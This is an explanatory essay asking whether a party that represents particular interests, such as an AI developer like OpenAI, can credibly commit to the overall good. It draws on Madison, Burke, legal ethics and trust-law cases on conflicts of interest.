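# Can a Party That Represents Particular Interests Credibly Act for the Overall Good?

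## What the question is

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, belongs mostly to investors and its own staff, and it has declared that it acts for humanity. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the declaration is in the company's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is legally bound to act loyally for another person or for a stated purpose. Trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, but the people they owe loyalty to are normally much easier to identify.

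An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models and offers them for others to use. A safety commitment is a developer's published promise about how it will test, restrict, delay or withhold AI systems.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganisation in October 2025 left a charitable foundation with 26% of the company and control of it, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors with the remaining 47%. OpenAI says it wants its mission and commercial success to "advance together", and they may well do so most of the time. But in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told an interviewer, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares this remark with the present arrangement.

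A newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits the sentence about fiduciary duty and keeps only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The older wording still matters because one of the Delaware attorney general's conditions for not opposing the reorganisation was that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

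OpenAI's rivals make similar declarations. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind, part of a conventional for-profit corporation, aims to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "the long-term benefit of humanity". When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it used the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warned there that it could not assure investors of achieving that purpose. Every prospectus contains such disclaimers, so the warning is weak evidence about the company's sincerity.

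The question is whether a decision-maker that represents particular interests can adopt a policy for the good of everyone its decisions affect, and whether it can give the rest of the world reason to believe that it has. The represented interests are those of whoever appoints, pays or owns the decision-maker. The question is much older than AI. A legislator answers to one district but votes on laws for a whole country, and a trustee manages a fund whose investments affect people who will never draw on it.

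### Four readings of the strict claim

The bluntest sceptical answer, here called the strict claim, is that anyone who represents particular interests must in effect pursue them and ignore conflicting ones. This differs from the claim that everyone is selfish, since a lawyer who gives up her weekends for a client is serving somebody else. It also doesn't apply when a company profits by serving the overall good, because then no interests conflict. The strict claim is ambiguous because people use "must" here in at least four senses, often within one argument.

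On the role reading, partiality is part of the job. A representative who gives up her principals' interests for the sake of strangers has failed at what she agreed to do, even if her motives are good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, in his view they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The evidence on this reading is mostly textual: statutes, rulings, professional codes, terms of appointment. How people in the role behave matters little, because a role can demand what hardly anyone does. The strict claim covers all representatives, so one role that requires its holder to weigh outsiders' interests is enough to refute it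 on this reading. The Delaware conditions seem to create such a role. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that on safety and security questions, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

The judgement reading concerns what people sincerely believe. Someone with a stake in an answer tends to find that answer convincing, which is why James Madison thought nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in the same news report that Silicon Valley contains "echo chambers" whose members "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". On her account, they might not even ask the right questions about what public benefit is. This is her opinion of a social group, and testing it would require giving the same facts to people with and without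 a stake, preferably assigned at random, and measuring how much their conclusions differ. A fuller test would also check whether the difference persists when people are warned about it or paid to be accurate.

On the incentives reading, motives and beliefs hardly matter. A party that keeps sacrificing the interests behind it loses its funding, its post or its market, and a more compliant party takes over. Lévesque comes close to the strict claim on these grounds, arguing that because AI is expensive and developers must keep raising money, they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Because this claim covers "any" tensions, one well-documented exception would make it false. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded the company a year after its reorganisation, similarly argues that it was "never realistic" to expect the mission to come ahead of profits when almost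 the same people sat on the charity's board and the company's. It adds that the law and OpenAI's agreement with the state of California require the mission to come first. It therefore rejects the role reading and asserts the incentives reading, and these positions are consistent.

How a party acts when its particular interests diverge from the overall good would help test the incentives reading. Kreps puts the "real test" at the point where public benefit "becomes costly". Cases in which the financial incentives changed while the people and their stated aims stayed the same would be especially useful. It would count for the reading if conduct changed with the incentives, and against it if conduct stayed the same.

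The remaining reading, which might be called the verification reading, is that the party may be sincere, clear-headed and free to act, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. Latsonas compares OpenAI to a friend, Ben, who lectures everyone for years about the harm that eating meat does, then orders a steak and explains that he has reconsidered. Ben may have learned something, or he may now hold himself to his old commitment less strictly, and his friends cannot tell which from what he orders. Greg Curtis, whose organisation is the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, raised a more practical version of this worry with Latsonas. Patagonia is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. Curtis said that this form leaves managers a lot of leeway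 in how they "self-report" on whether they are meeting their purpose.

Competitors are outsiders too. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. If a company with that much expertise cannot tell, the public is unlikely to do better. The relevant evidence here would show whether a sincere party can send a signal that an insincere one would find too burdensome to copy, and whether past declarations have predicted later conduct.

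Unlike the other readings, the verification reading questions the party's credibility without giving any reason to think that anyone pursues the represented interests. A policy is credible when an informed outsider has good reason to expect the party to follow it even when doing so hurts the party. Good motives are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A company that cares nothing for outsiders is credible if it would face ruinous fines for breaking its word. A well-meaning company may not be credible if nobody can inspect it.

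The remedy also depends on the reading. If the problem is the party's role, a legislature can rewrite its duties, though new duties will do little for a board that honestly misjudges a danger. If the problem is biased judgement, it may help to give the decision to someone without a stake. If it is bad incentives, it may help to change what the party stands to gain or lose by its choice, and if it is opacity, to have outsiders inspect what the party does.

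### The overall good

In this report, the overall good means what is best when everyone affected counts, including people the decision-maker does not represent. This definition leaves open how to count them. The simplest method is to add up everyone's gains and losses, but philosophers who write about the common good usually mean something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* distinguishes it from aggregate welfare, using the example of academic freedom at a university. Members of the university maintain that freedom together, as part of a shared effort to care for one another's interests in teaching and learning. Another reference entry, *Common Good, The*, traces the disagreement to different views of what a community is. Liberals tend to treat it as the sum of its members, while communitarians tend to treat it as something more.

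Developers' declarations shift between the total good and the common good. "Benefits all of humanity" could mean a large total or a gain for each person. The second is far more demanding, because the total can be large even if many people lose. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes of preserving "humanity's control over its own future", which people hold in common and could lose even while each of them grew richer. A developer that promises one kind of good and delivers the other has not kept its promise. But for most of what follows the total is enough, because the strict claim denies that outsiders' interests count at all, however one combines them.

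### A policy and a single act

An act is one choice in one case. A policy settles in advance what to do across a range of cases, including some that have not come up yet. For example, OpenAI commits in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The policy allows plenty of discretion, because the Charter names nobody to decide which rivals are value-aligned and OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

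In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". This act is better evidence than a sentence in a charter, because the company gave something up, but it does not settle what OpenAI will do next time, when it may have more to lose. NDTV Profit also reported a new general commitment from the company that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. Like a charter, this commitment is a policy, and it is so far untested.

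Policies can also change. Altman lists adaptability among OpenAI's principles and promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change. That is sensible in such an unpredictable field, but it means an outsider has to judge the procedure for revising a commitment as well as the commitment itself.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a decision-maker can choose among three options, with gains and losses on a common scale.

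| Option | Represented party | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| B | +6 | +4 | +10 |
| C | +2 | +12 | +14 |

Let *w*, the weight on others, be how much the decision-maker counts a gain to outsiders relative to an equal gain to those it represents. At *w* = 0 outsiders count for nothing, and at *w* = 1 the decision-maker is impartial. Options A, B and C then score 10 − 30*w*, 6 + 4*w* and 2 + 12*w*. A beats B when 34*w* is less than 4, and B beats C when 8*w* is less than 4, so the decision-maker picks A when *w* is below about 0.12, B from there up to 0.5, and C above that.

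The strict claim is the case *w* = 0. A fairly small increase in *w* rules out A, because the harm to others is three times the gain. If A harmed everyone else by only 3, the decision-maker would keep choosing it up to a weight of about 0.53. So a party can avoid doing enormous damage without being anywhere near impartial, provided that it foresees the damage.

The judgement reading concerns that proviso. A decision-maker with *w* = 0.3 picks B on the true figures. But if it has persuaded itself that A would cost others 9 instead of 30, A scores 7.3 against 7.2 for B, and it picks A, just as a party with no regard for others would. Incentives can have the opposite effect. With a fine of 5 on option A, a party with *w* = 0 nets only 5 from it and switches to B, even though it still gives no weight to others.

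We therefore learn rather little from seeing a party choose B. If the party weighs interests in the way described, estimates them correctly and faces no fine, its weight is between 0.12 and 0.5. But it may instead be following a different rule, which is to seek its own gain provided it does no net harm to others. That rule excludes A and selects B because B is the better remaining option for the represented party.

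More choices would help to tell these parties apart. If the benefit of C to everyone else rose from 12 to 1,000, a party that gave benefits to others a weight of even 0.01 would now pick C, although A would give it 8 points more. A party that only avoids net harm would still pick B, however large the benefit to others became.

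## Whether representing someone means taking their side

Legislators are a good first test of the role reading, because most of them answer to one part of a country but make laws for all of it. In *Federalist Papers #10 and #51*, two newspaper essays supporting the proposed American constitution, Madison called them "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine". His examples were debts, tariffs and taxes. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, some of the legislators voting are creditors and others are debtors. When it divides up a tax, the majority saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

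Madison meant this as a complaint. In the same passage he wrote that justice "ought to hold the balance" between debtors and creditors, and he compared the legislator to a judge with a stake in the case. Nobody thinks such a judge has a duty to favour himself. So Madison supports the view that legislators will take sides, but not that their office requires it.

His remedy doesn't depend on improving anyone's motives. "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm," he wrote, and even when they are, they would have to weigh remote and indirect effects against someone's immediate gain. He did hope that people in large electoral districts would choose better representatives, because they would have more candidates to pick from and a dishonest candidate would have to fool more voters. But he conceded that elections could also bring in men who would "betray the interests" of the people.

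Madison relied more on numbers to control factions. He defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared interest or passion runs against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. The other citizens can outvote a small faction. A majority faction is more dangerous, but Madison argued that a large republic contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. If it does, he thought, its members will struggle to find one another and act together. The second essay, which some editions credit to Alexander Hamilton, applies the same idea to the branches of government and describes it as "supplying, by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

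As a rough illustration, suppose that a country consists of equally large groups with one vote each, and that each group has a 40% chance, independently of the others, of gaining from some unjust law. A majority gains from the law about 35% of the time with three groups, 21% with 15, and about 2% with 101. But if each group's chance of gaining is 60%, adding groups makes a majority more likely to gain, from 65% of the time with three groups to about 98% with 101. Madison's remedy therefore fails when most voters profit from the same injustice. This can easily happen when the victims have no vote, like the several hundred thousand people held in slavery in the American republic of 1787.

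### Burke at Bristol

In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just sent him to Parliament that he would not always take their side. He was answering Henry Cruger, Bristol's other member, who thought that voters' instructions should bind the people they elect. Burke said he would give up his rest and pleasures for his constituents and always prefer their interest to his own, but he would not give up his judgement. He objected that instructions settle a question before the debate has begun, and that they come from people who may be three hundred miles away from the arguments.

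He went further, saying that if Bristol had an interest "evidently opposite to the real good of the rest of the Community", its member should be as far as anyone else from promoting it. He was directly rejecting the role reading. Burke held the office, and he told the people he represented that his duties to them excluded partiality when interests conflict.

According to the editor's introduction to the speech, Burke acted on his view, notably over trade with Ireland, and lost so much support in Bristol that he withdrew from the election there in 1780. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat, which he held until he retired in 1794. He had started out in a similar seat, where the voters were a landlord's tenants and voted as the landlord wished. Burke's role allowed him to act for the whole nation, but he lost the Bristol seat because he displeased his voters. He could act independently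 of them partly because he relied on a lord's patronage. His career is evidence against the role reading and some evidence for the incentives reading.

Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke thought of interests as few, fixed and objective, such as trade and agriculture, and that a town shared in one of them whatever its inhabitants thought. Judge (1999), in *Representation in Westminster in the 1990s*, adds that for Burke a constituency's interest ultimately agreed with the nation's. If that were true, a member who voted for the nation would never sacrifice his town's interest, only its mistaken opinions. Burke goes a little further in his Bristol speech, where he says that a local "Interest" as well as a "hasty Opinion" might conflict with the general good. But someone who doesn't share his belief that local and national interests agree in the long run will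 think the duty he described demands a much greater sacrifice than he thought.

Burke used the same idea of interests to explain how people without a vote could still have a spokesman, which he called virtual representation. Birmingham elected nobody, but it was a trading city like Bristol, so Bristol's member would speak for Birmingham's interest too. Judge points out that this works only if the member listens to his own voters and has to face them at elections, because their pressure keeps him attached to the interest the two cities share. Virtual representation doesn't help people whose interest no elected member shares.

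British politicians still cite Burke when they vote against their constituents or their party, but Judge gives a reason to be wary when they do. The political scientist Philip Cowley found that party was still the best predictor of how members voted on questions of conscience, such as those where party leaders let them vote as they like. In the 1992–97 parliament, parties were even more united on some of these questions than when their leaders gave strict orders. Members of a party may agree with one another, which would be why they joined it, but a politician's claim to be judging independently is still weak evidence that they are.

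### What ties an official to everyone else

In *Federalist* no. 35, Hamilton replied to critics who thought the new House of Representatives was too small to include members of every class. He argued that free voters would never elect such a body anyway, because artisans would choose merchants to speak for them. He thought a merchant or landowner in office would care about the other classes because he needed their votes to stay there, and because he and his descendants would have to live under the laws he made.

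These ties can make even a selfish representative weigh other people's interests, but only those of people who can vote or whom the law affects in the same way as him. A merchant who owns no land, for example, can vote for a land tax without having to pay it. Neither tie gives him a reason to consider foreigners. Hamilton also expected members of the learned professions to act as an "impartial arbiter" between landowners and merchants, because they formed no separate interest of their own. He was a lawyer himself, which may have biased him toward this view.

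The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more pessimistic. In *The Constituent Principle in the Various Forms of Government*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished three wills in a magistrate, an official who carries out the laws. The private will aims at the official's own advantage. The corporate will, which officials share, aims at the advantage of the government as a body. The general will aims at the good of the whole people. An earlier chapter, *Whether the general will is fallible*, distinguishes the general will from the sum of private wills, because the general will concerns only the interest people have in common.

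Rousseau thought each official has a private will of his own, a corporate will shared with the other officials and a general will shared with all citizens. In good lawmaking, he argued, the private will should count for nothing and the general will should govern the other two. By nature the order is the reverse, because a will is more active the fewer people share it, so each official is "first of all himself, then a magistrate, and then a citizen". Adding officials brings the corporate will closer to the general will but makes the government slower and weaker. A single ruler acts with the most vigour, but the government's corporate will is then just his private will.

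Rousseau called these relations incontestable. He argued that nearly every magistrate has some function of government, while no single citizen exercises any part of the people's sovereign power, so private wills influence the government's acts much more than they influence the people's acts. This shows that officials have more opportunity to follow their private wills, but not that those wills are stronger. His ranking is still plausible as a guess about psychology, and it distinguishes devotion to one's own group from both selfishness and public spirit. An official who gives up evenings and income for his department has overcome his private will, and may well feel public-spirited, but he is serving the department. The same can be true of an engineer who turns down a better salary out of devotion to her company.

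Even so, Rousseau does not support the strict claim. He thought the role demands the general will, and that officials do have it, though weakly. On this view, they give other people's interests a little weight rather than none.

### Whose good and whose judgement

Political theorists have turned the disagreement between Burke and Cruger into two models, the delegate and the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines a delegate as a representative who follows the preferences that constituents express, and a trustee as one who follows his own understanding of what is best. These definitions don't imply that the delegate serves his district and the trustee serves the country.

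Andrew Rehfeld, an American political theorist, argued in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the two labels combine three separate matters: the representative's aim (the good of all or of a part), whose judgement he relies on (his own or somebody else's), and how responsive he is to sanctions, such as the threat of losing the next election. With two options for each, there are eight kinds of representative, and the old debate covers only two of them. If we ignore sanctions, it is easy to find examples of the other combinations.

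| | Relies on own judgement | Relies on others' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at the good of all | The member Burke described | A member who votes as a national referendum directs |
| Aims at the good of a part | The manager of a pension fund | An ambassador under instructions |

A pension manager may be free to invest as she thinks best, without any instructions from her members, but she uses that freedom for them alone, so she is independent without being impartial. Similarly, if a company's shareholders stop giving its board orders, the board becomes more independent, but it may go on pursuing their returns with more skill than they could. A reform meant to make the board impartial therefore has to change its aim as well. Delaware's conditions for OpenAI are meant to do this by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

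Rehfeld's third distinction, how strongly a representative responds to sanctions, bears on Madison's pessimism. A representative who responds strongly will follow whoever can punish him, and outsiders usually can't. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends paying more attention to selection, which means choosing people who already want to do what the job requires. This is attractive for outsiders because a representative who cares about them doesn't need to be threatened. But it requires recognising such people and continuing to choose them, which is the problem Madison gave up on.

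A company does not become humanity's representative by saying that it works for humanity. On the formal view of representation, the people represented must authorise someone to act for them and be able to hold that person to account. In an earlier theory, Rehfeld required only that a relevant audience accept someone as the representative. Humanity did not appoint OpenAI and can't dismiss it, and it is hard to say which audience could accept the company on everyone's behalf. OpenAI still represents the interests of its owners, funders and controlling foundation. But it can act for other people's good without representing them, just as a passer-by can pull a stranger out of a river without being his agent.

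### The advocate

Lawyers are a harder case than legislators, because clients pay them to take sides. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the Harvard law professor Charles Fried compared the attorney to a "special purpose friend". Kennedy (2025), in a tribute to Fried, quotes his premise that we are "entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and to give it to whomever we choose. Few people would blame a woman for spending the evening on a friend's troubles while strangers have worse ones. Fried thought a lawyer may likewise side with a client, even an unsavoury one.

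This permission to be partial covers only part of our concern. It would justify giving other people's interests a weight below 1, but a weight of 0 would need a further argument. Friendship also lets me help a friend move house before I help you, but it doesn't normally entitle me to injure third parties, for example by helping him dump his rubbish in your garden.

A more ambitious defence, which Applbaum (2000) sets out and then attacks in *Ethics for Adversaries*, relies on a division of labour. On this view, people in certain professional roles do not have to weigh everything that matters, because the institution will take account of whatever each of them leaves out. For example, the defence lawyer thinks about the accused, the prosecutor thinks about the crime, and between them they put everything relevant before the court.

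Applbaum separates three versions of this argument. The strongest is that results are better when everyone is partisan than when everyone tries to be impartial, as people often claim about competitive markets. A conditional version is that if some people are going to be partisan then everyone should be, though it might be better still if nobody were. The most modest is that the institution neutralises the harm that partisans would otherwise do. Applbaum attributes this last version to Madison, disagreeing with readers who think Madison was enthusiastic about partisanship.

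All three versions depend on how the institution works. In a courtroom, each side needs a competent advocate, or nobody will mention what the other lawyer leaves out. Somebody without a stake has to decide the case. There must also be rules about what advocates may do, with penalties for breaking them, because a judge cannot weigh evidence that a lawyer has destroyed.

The philosopher David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), described the defence as a chain of reasons. The lawyer justifies what she did by her professional duty, the duty by her role, the role by the adversary system, and the system by the good it does, so her excuse can be no stronger than the argument for the system. Luban thought that argument fairly strong in criminal defence, where an individual faces the power of the state. In other areas of law he found only a pragmatic argument, that the system is not clearly worse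 than the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That is reason enough to keep the system, but it does little to excuse a lawyer who does somebody serious harm.

Applbaum objects that even a good institution doesn't automatically excuse what people do inside it. A society may benefit from many conflicting opinions, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt or spread a false one. He imagines a country, Badland, whose inhabitants cheat and poison each other for their own gain. In neighbouring Roland, the same people do the same things to each other, but always on behalf of a client. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono because she owes Arista the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that will let Bono dump toxic waste, at a risk to Comity's health. The people of Roland are proud of their loyalty, but they suffer exactly as much as they do in Badland.

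A defender of lawyers can reply that Roland seems to lack judges and decent rules, so it fails the conditions above. I think this reply answers the example but not Applbaum's main point. Agreeing to act for someone can't by itself make a wrong act right, since a contract killer has also made a promise.

In practice, lawyers give some weight to interests other than their clients'. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to offer evidence they know to be false, even when it would win the case, and allow them to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a reasonably certain death. So even the role that comes closest to the strict claim includes duties to the court and some freedom to protect other people.

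### People without an advocate

An AI developer might defend itself as a lawyer does, by saying that it looks after its investors and customers while governments, courts, campaigners and rival companies look after everyone else. Whether this defence works depends on the same conditions as in the courtroom.

Rival developers are not much use as advocates for the public. Opposing lawyers argue for opposite verdicts, so their exaggerations tend to offset each other. But two developers competing for the same customers may both want to release their systems sooner, in which case their efforts reinforce each other. Competition protects customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but it doesn't protect someone who never bought anything and loses his savings to a fraud that a model made easier.

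Governments and campaigners speak for some outsiders, but people in countries with little influence over American companies and people not yet born have to hope that somebody will take up their cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "something that is being left out" among the components of political representation on almost any account. A legislature can at least hear from excluded people once they get the vote, whereas some effects of an AI system might be irreversible by the time anyone spoke up.

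Virtual representation helps a little here, because a developer's staff and investors would suffer in a worldwide catastrophe along with everyone else. This is a version of Hamilton's tie between lawmakers and the laws they live under. That tie is much weaker for harms that fall mainly on others, such as lost jobs in an industry where none of them work. Even when everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, people's interests differ, because an investor who expects enormous wealth from success may accept a risk of death that someone with no shares would refuse.

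The condition of a neutral judge is less well met. Under a safety commitment, the developer normally decides whether its own system is safe enough to release, so it is both judge and party, which was Madison's objection to legislators. OpenAI's directors are supposed to set aside stockholders' interests when they decide such questions, but they also direct a company that needs revenue.

AI developers are bound by the enforced laws on fraud and contracts like anybody else, but it is less clear which standards bind them when they build the most dangerous systems. A trial lawyer knows which rules bind the other side, whereas OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't know which safety standards bind its rivals.

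Developers can therefore use this defence for some decisions but not others. In a patent suit between two developers, or a price negotiation with a large bank, each party has lawyers and a court can enforce the rules, so a developer can justifiably take its own side. Lobbying is less clear, because legislators hear from other people only if those people can afford to take part. When a developer decides whether to release a system that could seriously harm outsiders, nobody else is responsible for considering their interests, so the developer has to do it.

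### Partial acts under an impartial policy

A subtler way to reconcile partisanship with the overall good is to choose policies by counting everybody equally. The best policy may then permit or even require people to take sides in particular cases. A hospital, for example, may do best for all its patients if each doctor concentrates on her own. This two-level reply applies impartiality to the policy rather than to each act, so an impartial person can have a reason to act partially.

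Suppose a town tries 100 people for crimes each year, of whom 80 are guilty. If defence lawyers abandon every client they believe is guilty, they will sometimes abandon an innocent one. Suppose the courts then convict five innocent people and acquit no guilty ones, but convict one innocent person and acquit six guilty ones if lawyers defend everyone as well as they can. The second policy leads to four fewer wrongful convictions and six more wrongful acquittals. It is better if a wrongful conviction is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, including the harm an acquittal causes to future victims.

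Under this policy, a lawyer defends a client even when she feels sure he is guilty. In that one case, it might be better if she didn't. But the lawyers who would have abandoned the five innocent people also felt sure, and she can't tell from how sure she feels that her judgment is more reliable than theirs.

The result depends on the institution. Suppose the judge simply sides with the better-paid lawyer, so that 60 guilty people go free instead of six. A wrongful conviction would then have to be 15 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal to justify the same partisanship. The English jurist William Blackstone set a lower ratio when he said that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

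Applbaum would not be satisfied with this arithmetic. He concedes that on a consequentialist view, where only the sum of benefits and burdens matters, there is no deep objection to an adversary profession that breaks even. But he thinks we owe each person who bears a burden a reason she could reasonably accept. We may have one in the trial example, because the victims of the six guilty people who go free could themselves be wrongly accused one day, and would then want a lawyer who did not abandon them. Such a reason is much harder to find for people who bear a policy's burdens and could never benefit from it.

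The two-level reply becomes an excuse when nobody has taken the first step. Applbaum's extreme case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then, through the Terror, executed each defeated faction with the same professional detachment. Sanson could have argued that any state needs an executioner who doesn't question his orders. But that argument would have applied equally well under every government he served, whatever its reasons for killing people, so it can't show that the killings were justified.

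An AI developer can make a two-level argument too. It might argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that humanity will do better if careful companies lead, so a careful company should compete as hard as it can. If the premises are true, this could justify a good deal of ordinary commercial ambition. But the company is judging its own carefulness, and it profits from concluding that it is careful. The argument is also so general that it could be used to defend almost any release, including one that made the company careless.

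One way to test whether such a policy constrains the company is to ask when it would require the company to lose something, and who would decide that such a case had arrived. OpenAI's Charter meets the first part of this test by promising to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival, but it doesn't specify who would decide when to do so. A developer could also ask whether it would grant its competitors the same permission on the same evidence. If it thinks a rival with an equally good safety record should hold back, it is relying on something other than an impartial policy.

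## Whether the law allows two loyalties

A company that profits from judging itself to be careful has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could distort a judgement it is responsible for making. The English courts adopted their strictest rule about such conflicts three hundred years ago, in a case about a market.

According to the case report of *Keech v. Sanford* on judy.legal, a man left a lease on a market's profits to a trustee for the benefit of a child. As the lease was running out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a right to profits gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, so he needed a tenant's binding promise, which a child couldn't give. The trustee then took the lease for himself.

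In this case, usually spelled Keech v Sandford (1726), the Lord Chancellor made the trustee hand over the lease and all the profits since the renewal. He didn't accuse the trustee of fraud, but he thought that if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for their beneficiaries, few landlords would renew for a beneficiary. In the judgment (Casemine, *Keech v. Sandford*), he granted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease.

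Later judges applied the same strictness to sales. A paper from the Supreme Court of Western Australia quotes the English judge Robert Megarry, who said in Tito v Waddell (No 2) that if a trustee sells trust property to himself, any beneficiary can cancel the sale "however fair the transaction". American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because the court stops asking questions once it knows the trustee was on both sides of the deal. Leslie (2010), in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, gives the example of a trustee who is also an accountant and hires his own firm, at its usual rates, to prepare the trust's tax returns. If he didn't get permission first, the beneficiaries can either keep the arrangement or sue and win without proving any loss.

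Trust law comes closer to the strict claim than anything in the last section. A trustee must run the trust only for its beneficiaries, giving no weight to strangers' interests or his own. But one trust can have beneficiaries who want different things. A widow may receive the income for life, while her stepchildren get whatever is left when she dies. She wants investments that pay well now, they want ones that grow, and the trustee has a duty to be fair to both. The person who sets up a trust can also permit a particular conflict in advance, or create a charitable trust that serves a purpose instead of named people. Trust law therefore allows two loyalties if the person who created the trust put both into it, but it forbids the trustee to add one himself.

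### Whether to ask if the deal was fair

In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) argued that the strict rule prevents too many good deals. Conflicts of interest are everywhere, and most people handle them reasonably well. A dentist who recommends a gold crown will profit from fitting it, and some dentists cheat, but we don't forbid dentists to treat the teeth they diagnose. Langbein would have courts still presume that a conflicted deal is invalid, but let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving that he made the deal prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

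Langbein argues that when the rule took hold, the courts that supervised trusts were so bad at establishing facts that it made sense to spare them the effort. Courts now have much better procedures, and trustees have to keep better records and disclose more. Langbein also points out that the rule has acquired many exceptions. For example, banks that act as trustees can deposit trust money with themselves. And when a trustee asks a court for permission in advance, the judge considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest, which is the inquiry the strict rule is supposed to avoid. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Trustee self-dealing in the light of the EF settlements cases*, English courts have occasionally been flexible too, when a trustee could show that a deal helped the beneficiaries on terms that a stranger might have offered.

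Leslie replied to Langbein later that year in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (William & Mary Law Review), arguing that courts cannot detect subtle disloyalty. A trustee who sells a little too cheaply, or picks his own firm over a slightly better one, will usually have a plausible explanation. In her 2010 article she adds that many beneficiaries are children or know little about money, that they usually can't sell their interest and leave, and that a trust has no share price they could watch for signs of trouble. The strict rule also blocks fewer good deals than it seems to, because a trustee can ask for approval first.

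Langbein's rule helps beneficiaries only if courts reverse enough of the bad deals it lets through. Suppose the strict rule deters 100 conflicted deals, of which 60 would have gained the beneficiaries $5,000 each and 40 would have cost them $15,000 each. Under Langbein's rule, the beneficiaries gain $300,000 from the good deals and lose up to $600,000 from the bad ones, so they gain overall only if courts reverse more than half of the bad ones. Courts would have to reverse a larger share if trustees responded to the softer rule by proposing more bad deals, or if trustees could have got approval for most of the good ones anyway.

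American charities mostly follow the softer rule that applies to companies, and Leslie describes two that dealt differently with the same man, Ezra Merkin. He chaired Yeshiva University's investment committee and put millions of dollars of its endowment into a hedge fund he controlled. New York's attorney general alleged that he then passed the money on to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Merkin was also on the investment committee of the UJA Federation, which didn't invest with him because it barred directors from managing its money and hired only managers whose strategies it understood. Two charities don't prove much, and the requirement to understand the strategy might have been enough without the ban, but the ban applied whether or not anyone suspected Merkin.

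Conflicted directors are often sincere, which makes them harder to catch. Robert Crowe was a trustee of Suffolk University while it paid his lobbying firm $10,000 a month. When reporters asked about it, he said, "To even insinuate there is a conflict is wrong."

### What impartiality costs

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) makes an argument about public institutions that resembles Langbein's about trusts. The title refers to the maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Madison applied this maxim to legislators, but Vermeule calls it a half-truth.

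Sometimes nobody impartial is available to make a decision. At the US Constitutional Convention, Madison said it would be "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also didn't want the states to pay them, since that would make them dependent on the states. He suggested tying their pay to the price of wheat or some other commodity. Most delegates disliked any fixed standard, and they left Congress to set its own pay by law. Several thought the risk was small, perhaps because voters would notice.

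Even when an impartial decision-maker is available, they may know less than the people with a stake in the decision, who have the strongest reason to learn about it. In Withrow v Larkin (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, because a ban on combining these jobs would have disrupted too many agencies that worked well. Vermeule concludes that objecting that someone is judging their own cause is never enough. One also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. He concedes that such trade-offs are "hardly amenable to precise analysis".

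One of his examples is tennis. In the early rounds of local tournaments, players call the balls on their own side in or out, because referees are expensive. Each player has a reason to be fair as long as her opponent can retaliate. But that reason weakens towards the end of the match, and players make more self-serving calls.

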